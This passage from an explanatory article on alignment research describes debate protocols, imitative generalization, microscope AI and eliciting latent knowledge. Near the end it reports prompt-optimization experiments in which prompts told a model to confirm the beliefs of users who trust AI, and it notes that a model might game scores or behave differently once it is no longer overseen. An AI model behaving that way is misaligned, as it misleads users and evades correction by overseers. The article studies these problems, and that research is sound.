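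5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. At the bottom, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 60% and Alice says that is too low. If his probabilities for her subclaims imply 80%, she gains 0.2 times the stakes for that round, and Bob loses the same amount. The stakes rise each round so that if Alice exposes Bob's lies late in the debate, she more than recovers her earlier losses. Alice also receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's first probability favours her answer.

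The logic example shows why Alice no longer benefits from obfuscation. Bob knows that F is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. He gives A and A ⇒ F 50% each and says that exactly one of them is false. At each further level he halves the chance that any particular claim is the false one, until he gives each claim at the bottom a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true. His probabilities are always consistent, so Alice gains nothing on the way down. At the bottom she can say that his probability for a claim is too low. She gains 1/1,024 in the 1,023 cases out of 1,024 where she is right and loses 1,023/1,024 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero.

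Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average gains close to zero, apart from the opening reward, without using vastly more computation than she does. The proof starts with a crude set of probabilities and corrects them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because it requires knowing the true answers. So the proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training would find it. It also assumes that the debaters have similar abilities. Irving acknowledged in the comments that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

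### What honest arguments need

To win honestly, Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the claim they support has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. Co-authors Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error.

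Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 12 steps that all have to hold, the chance of a flaw somewhere can be 12 times the chance of a flaw in any one step, so ρ is 12.

A dishonest Bob can exploit such a chain even if every step is true. He says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one of the 12 steps is false, with each equally likely. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but whichever step Alice chooses, he is off by only 1/12. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument with 12 steps, so the two situations look the same under the protocol. If the stakes don't rise steeply enough, honest Alice therefore loses.

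Raising the stakes twelvefold each round would restore her advantage, but the number of debates needed before the training signal becomes useful grows in proportion to ρ raised to the number of rounds. With five rounds, this factor is 4⁵ = 1,024 for arguments like the one about the drug and 12⁵ = 248,832 for chains of 12 steps. For the chains, this is no better than ordinary debate with an opponent who picks branches at random.

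The protocol therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer. It still won't reward her for false answers on average over many questions, though it may in a single debate.

Alice can make an argument more stable by adding independent pieces of evidence, so that no single one is decisive. But the proof's upper limit on Bob's computation grows in proportion to q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With two subclaims, the factor 2³ᑫ is 64, and with 12 it is about 69 billion. Bob may need much less computation in practice, but the theorem guarantees a practical amount only when each claim has few subclaims. The judge would also have to recognise whether the pieces of evidence were independent, which Brown-Cohen and Irving leave as an open question.

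### How much does this change?

Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but wrote in the comments on the 2025 post that it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected it to change, though the July 2026 version still has it.

Barnes hoped that the problem might rarely arise in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that can recognise when debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. Judges could then trust some long, unstable arguments, such as the proof that a primality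 test works.

Irving agreed and said that he and his colleagues hoped to see more experiments with people and to build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments. Barnes's main disagreement was with Jacob Pfau, who asked why she didn't consider the result a significant update. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation only has to prevent true answers from winning, but said that the result should then still be news to most people who knew about the problem. Or she might think that the proof's guarantee of an efficient Bob was too weak to matter in practice.

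Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as one of getting true answers accepted. The 2020 post was about how to distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the new protocol could do that for the post's examples. She had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

The theorem supports her on this point, since the protocol rejects both kinds of argument when they are unstable. This still improves safety, because a developer would rather lose a true answer than train a model to lie. But it falls short of Barnes's original aim of learning everything the model knows. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a further protocol, likewise credits prover-estimator debate with avoiding obfuscated arguments only when a problem can be broken down in a sufficiently stable way.

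How much is lost depends on how often true answers have stable arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work doesn't settle this. Pfau proposed studying it by showing debaters a proof from a textbook and having a judge who couldn't see the proof decide whether it used a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof was more natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this setup.

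## What is imitative generalization, and would it work?

Prover-estimator debate, like the older versions, needs an argument that debaters can break into parts. Two physicists who disagree about method may not have such an argument. Suppose one debater says that using conservation of energy is more likely to give the right answer than adding up the forces. When the judge asks why, the debater can only say that they have tried both methods on many problems and energy worked better. The other debater reports the opposite experience.

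Barnes told AXRP that in an ordinary debate over the physics dispute, the first debater would claim that the energy method did better in both halves of the training examples, and the opponent would challenge the claim about one half. She called this impractical. Imitative generalization, which Christiano proposed in 2020 as "learning the prior", goes through the data once and produces a body of background knowledge, z*, that people can consult. If z* is too long to read, debate or IDA can help them. The judge can then settle the physics dispute by looking up when energy arguments tend to work.

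A developer without z* has three options when an answer depends on a large dataset. They can go through the data again each time, which is too slow; refuse to trust the answer, which wastes what the model has learned; or hope the answer is right, which is unsafe.

### Rules that fit the data equally well

The proposal is also meant to address a problem with how neural networks generalize. The usual way to answer new questions is to train a network on labelled data, D, and run it on the unlabelled questions, D′. But many rules can fit D and give different answers on D′, and the network may learn one that people would not accept.

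Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) uses the example of a network that learns to recognise dog breeds. Every husky in D is standing on snow, while some huskies in D′ are on grass. The network may learn that a lot of white pixels in the bottom half of a picture means "husky", which works perfectly on D but fails on the huskies on grass.

Misclassifying a dog is harmless, but the same kind of error could occur when D contains the questions people can answer and D′ the ones they can't. A network that gives the most accurate answer it can and a network that predicts what people would say will give the same answers to most of the questions in D. The second network scores better where the labellers made mistakes, because it predicts those mistakes. Barnes feared that training might therefore favour an agent that reasons about how to get a high score, and she had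 no idea what such an agent would do later.

People can often reject a bad rule even when they don't know the right one. Someone who has never heard of huskies still knows that a breed's name should depend on the dog and not on the ground under it. Imitative generalization uses that judgement to choose between rules that fit D equally well.

### How it works

The method looks for the z that maximises

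log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over all the examples (x, y) in D.

Prior(z) is how plausible people find z before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that they give to answer y for question x if they take z as true. In Barnes's version the training has four steps:

1. People compare candidate z's and say which is more plausible. A model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People take a z as true and judge how plausible an answer is to a question from D. A second model learns to predict these judgements.
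3. The system searches for the z with the highest total, using both models to do the scoring. As the search reaches new candidates, people judge those too and the developers retrain the models.
4. People use the winner, z*, to answer a sample of questions from D′. A third model learns to imitate them and answers the rest.

The retraining in step 3 matters because a search would otherwise tend to find z's that the first two models overrate.

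The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, by which the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. If the examples are independent once z is fixed, the likelihood is a product of one factor per example, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum. People therefore only have to consider one example at a time, and a computer can add up the results for billions of them. The aim is to find what people would believe if they could read all of D and learn all they could from it.

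Taken literally, the formula picks only the most probable z, even if another is almost as probable. Christiano wanted z itself to include uncertainty, for instance that each person with a disease infects between two and three others. The first term then penalizes z according to how far its probabilities are from the ones people started with. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a critical walkthrough of the idea, argues that the concrete versions so far still seem to pick a single best z.

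None of the three models has to answer questions unlike those it was trained on. The third model, for example, is trained on a random sample of D′ and then answers other questions from D′. People generalize from D to D′ using z*, and a developer who doubts one of the model's answers can ask people the same question.

### The husky example in numbers

Suppose D contains 100 photographs and the search compares two rules for recognising a husky. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

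| Rule | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| A husky is a picture with a lot of white in the bottom half | −15 | −10 | −25 |

A log likelihood of −10 over 100 photographs means that people using the rule typically give the correct label a probability of about 90%. The two rules fit the data equally well, so only the prior distinguishes them. The first rule's log prior is higher by 10, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the second.

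Barnes told AXRP that a third candidate could spoil this: copy the output of this big neural network. The network has already learned to fit D, so suppose this candidate has a log likelihood of −2, or a probability of about 98% on a typical photograph. Its total is then its log prior minus 2, and it loses to the wolf rule only if its log prior is below −13. People would have to find it about 3,000 times less plausible than the wolf rule, and they may not find "this network labels dogs correctly" that implausible. If it wins, the developers are back to trusting a network on photographs unlike the ones it learned from.

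More data makes this harder to avoid. With 1,000 photographs and the same accuracy, the log likelihoods become −100 and −20, so the log prior for copying the network would have to be below −85. The prior counts only once, while each extra photograph adds to the network's lead. With enough data, a low prior therefore can't rule out copying the network unless some readable z predicts about as well. Barnes wanted a way of writing z that made this possible, so that if anyone could extract structure from the network and show it to people, a z containing that structure would score higher than an instruction to trust a black box.

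### Text or an annotated network?

The simplest z is a long text, such as a guidebook to dog breeds. Barnes's post lists three problems with this. The text may be too long for people to use without help. A good text is also hard to search for, because training a network depends on knowing how a tiny change to each weight would affect the score, and text can't be adjusted in the same way. The most serious problem is that some knowledge may be very hard to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs from written instructions alone, who would have to go through each picture pixel by pixel to calculate where the edges were.

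She suggests instead making z a neural network with notes on what its parts do. The notes might label neuron 327 as responding to dogs' ears and the last neuron as responding to huskies. The blind person could then run the network, find that the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat had all fired, and answer "husky" without needing to know how the network finds an edge. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together, and could start from a network already trained on D.

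The notes could be wrong in two ways. If a note describes a boat detector as an ear detector, people who rely on it will mislabel the dogs in D, and the likelihood will fall. But if a note describes a snow detector as a husky detector, people will still do well on D, because every husky there is on snow. This mistake can only be penalized through the prior. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector gets no input from the detectors for ears, tail and fur, and rate z as implausible.

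In principle this also deals with the instruction to copy the network. An annotated network can predict exactly as well as the same network without notes, so the likelihoods are equal and the prior determines which is chosen. In practice this works only if people can learn enough from the notes to judge the network, and Barnes wrote that it wasn't clear what kind of notes could make that possible.

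### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, had a similar idea called microscope AI. Developers would train a network, examine what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the network to make decisions. They would not have to deploy anything resembling an agent, and they could inspect each piece of knowledge before relying on it. OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons in vision networks respond to, was an early step toward this. Barnes says the team behind it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

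Microscope AI starts with a trained network and tries to turn it into something readable, while imitative generalization searches among readable interpretations from the start. Both fail if no readable version of the network's knowledge exists. But imitative generalization adds a way to test an interpretation, by checking whether people who rely on it get the right answers on D.

This overlap was one reason Barnes wanted more people to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. She also thought interpretability would help even if nobody learned everything a model knew. There may be a period when a model can think about deceiving people but can't yet get away with it, and better interpretability tools would make its plans harder to hide. She credited Richard Ngo with the suggestion that even a rough idea of which parts of a network represent the world and which parts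 pursue goals might let developers keep the first and remove the second.

Barnes told AXRP that the notes on a network might look a bit like the circuits that Olah and his colleagues had described in existing models, where one detector feeds into another. For her proposal to work, the notes would have to be accurate, but people would also have to be able to predict the network's answers from them and see when its reasoning was implausible, which is much harder.

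### Could anyone find z*?

Finding z* has to be nearly as easy as training a network on D directly, or developers will just train the network. Christiano expected it to be harder, since the system has to search for z while also learning how people would use it. He suggested having people propose changes to z and training a model to imitate them, so that the search covers only the sort of z a person might write. It also helps that the models predicting people's judgements need to be accurate only for z's close to the current one. He was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve engineering problems of this kind unless the problems turned out to be impossible. Barnes was more cautious in the interview. She knew of no version of imitative generalization that seemed likely to work, and she thought one of the changes needed to make the method practical might break it.

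In imitative generalization, z gets a good score only if people can make good predictions with it. An easier scheme would reward a model for accurate predictions and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but nothing would tie the explanation to how the model made its predictions.

Protein folding is a harder case. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has learned patterns that Barnes thought would be hopelessly inefficient to write out as text, and readers wouldn't understand the text anyway. An annotated network avoids some of this by leaving the low-level calculations as black boxes. That works for dogs because people already have a word for "ear" and can tell whether an ear detector makes sense. If the useful features of a protein don't match any human concept, people can't tell which combinations of features are plausible, so they have little basis for a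 prior.

### Answers too rare to show up in training

Even with a perfect z*, the model that imitates people might occasionally do something terrible. A reader raised this problem in response to Christiano's proposal. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 human answers and then answers 100,000 questions. If each question carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic answer, the model has a 90% chance of giving none during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards.

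Christiano agreed that training on a random sample guarantees good behaviour only on average, but he replied that without something like z*, people couldn't tell which answers were catastrophic. Once they can, developers can use adversarial training, searching for inputs that produce bad answers and training the model on them. He saw this as the ordinary problem of making a model robust, and he accepted that an image classifier trained his way could still be fooled by slightly altered pictures.

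This is a fair defence of the proposal's purpose, but it leaves a large problem to other methods. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a model might keep track of the date, or work out when nobody can modify it any longer. A sample of D′ collected during training would then differ from later questions in the one respect the model responds to, and developers might never find an input that revealed how the model would behave later.

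### How plausible is a whole library?

Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), raised a difficulty with the first term of the formula. People can say how plausible one statement is, but the method needs the probability that everything in z is true. Take four statements that describe a husky as a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog in slightly different words, each with a 90% chance of being true. They are almost certainly all true or all false together, so the chance that all four are true is also about 90%. Multiplying the four probabilities would give 66%, and multiplying 100 such probabilities would give about 1 in 38,000. If z also contains an unrelated statement with a 90% chance of being true, such as that tomatoes are usually red, it is right to multiply by that probability, and the total falls to about 81%.

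Sorting the statements into related groups doesn't solve this. A language model can generate a long series of statements that gradually changes from huskies to tomatoes, each closely related to the next, so there is no natural place to divide them.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested using debate to estimate the probability of z. If one debater says it is 10⁻³⁰ and the other says 10⁻²⁴, they can split z in half, find the half they disagree about, and repeat until they reach a single sentence. Shah granted that a judge couldn't immediately say how probable that sentence is given the rest of z, but thought that further debate could settle it. Irving replied that neither of them knew what such a debate would look like or whether a person could check it. He hoped that small groups of statements might be enough to estimate the probability of the whole.

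*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show why this can't always work. Consider three statements about a roll: it is 1 or 2, it is 1 or 3, and it is 2 or 3. Any two are true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. Now change the last statement to "it is 1 or 4". Any two are still true together a quarter of the time, but now all three are too. A judge who looked only at pairs could not tell the two cases apart, and a dishonest debater could exploit that. Irving thought the approach might still be safe if researchers understood how it fails and left a large enough margin for error.

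He also thought imitative generalization could add to cross-examination by exposing contradictions between debates. Suppose a government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. A model could recommend the stimulus in one debate and the higher wage in another without contradicting itself in either. Scoring z as a whole would expose the conflict. Evan Hubinger suggested doing this within debate by letting a debater ask what the opponent would have said about a different question before the opponent saw the current one.

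### From writing z to reading the network

Christiano first imagined z as something much larger than a neural network, with a second model producing whichever part people needed. About a year later he wrote, in a comment quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, that z* would have to reflect the structure of the untrusted network itself. Irving also thought z would probably end up being the network's weights. If they are right, most of the work is interpreting a trained network, and imitative generalization becomes hard to distinguish from microscope AI.

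The next project from Christiano's new organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), took the trained network as its starting point. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show. A plan that tampers with the cameras could look excellent on screen but be a disaster. The model has the information to tell the difference, and the problem is how to train it to report that information. ARC looked for an answer by having a "builder" propose training methods while a "breaker" tried to describe a case in which each would fail. Researchers are still working on stating the problem exactly. Friedl and colleagues (2026) give a formal definition using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions and the things it cares about affect one another.

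### Tests with prompts

The closest thing to a test of imitative generalization comes from research on prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a model to do well at a task. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. Prompt optimization leaves the weights alone and has a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, keeping the versions that earn the most reward. Whatever the system learns should then be readable in the prompt, as it would be in z. A reader who noted the similarity said they knew of no earlier experiments on imitative generalization.

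Biddulph and Carroll deliberately used three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, simulated users asked about odd beliefs, and the model got more reward for agreeing with users who trusted AI and correcting those who were sceptical. The best prompts explicitly told the model to look at the user's history and confirm the beliefs of anyone who took advice without checking it. On all three tasks, prompts that led to frequent cheating described it more reliably than models trained by reinforcement learning did in their written reasoning. When another language model deleted the instructions to cheat from the prompts, cheating fell and performance on the real goal improved.

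The results also support some of the worries about text. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, and Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. Some edited prompts still contained traces of the cheating. For example, an instruction to use jargon such as "quantum" and "RFID" still encouraged the model to confirm users' delusions. And if a model already cheated before the process began, the cheating might never appear in the prompt.

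This experiment had no prior, since the objectionable instructions were removed only after the search had finished. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes a search that does include one, scoring each prompt partly on how well it fits the data and partly on how well a language model predicts its wording. The resulting prompts did better on new examples. This is close to Christiano's formula, but predictable wording is a poor substitute for a person's judgement of whether something is true, because an instruction like "Copy the output of this neural network" is also an ordinary sentence.
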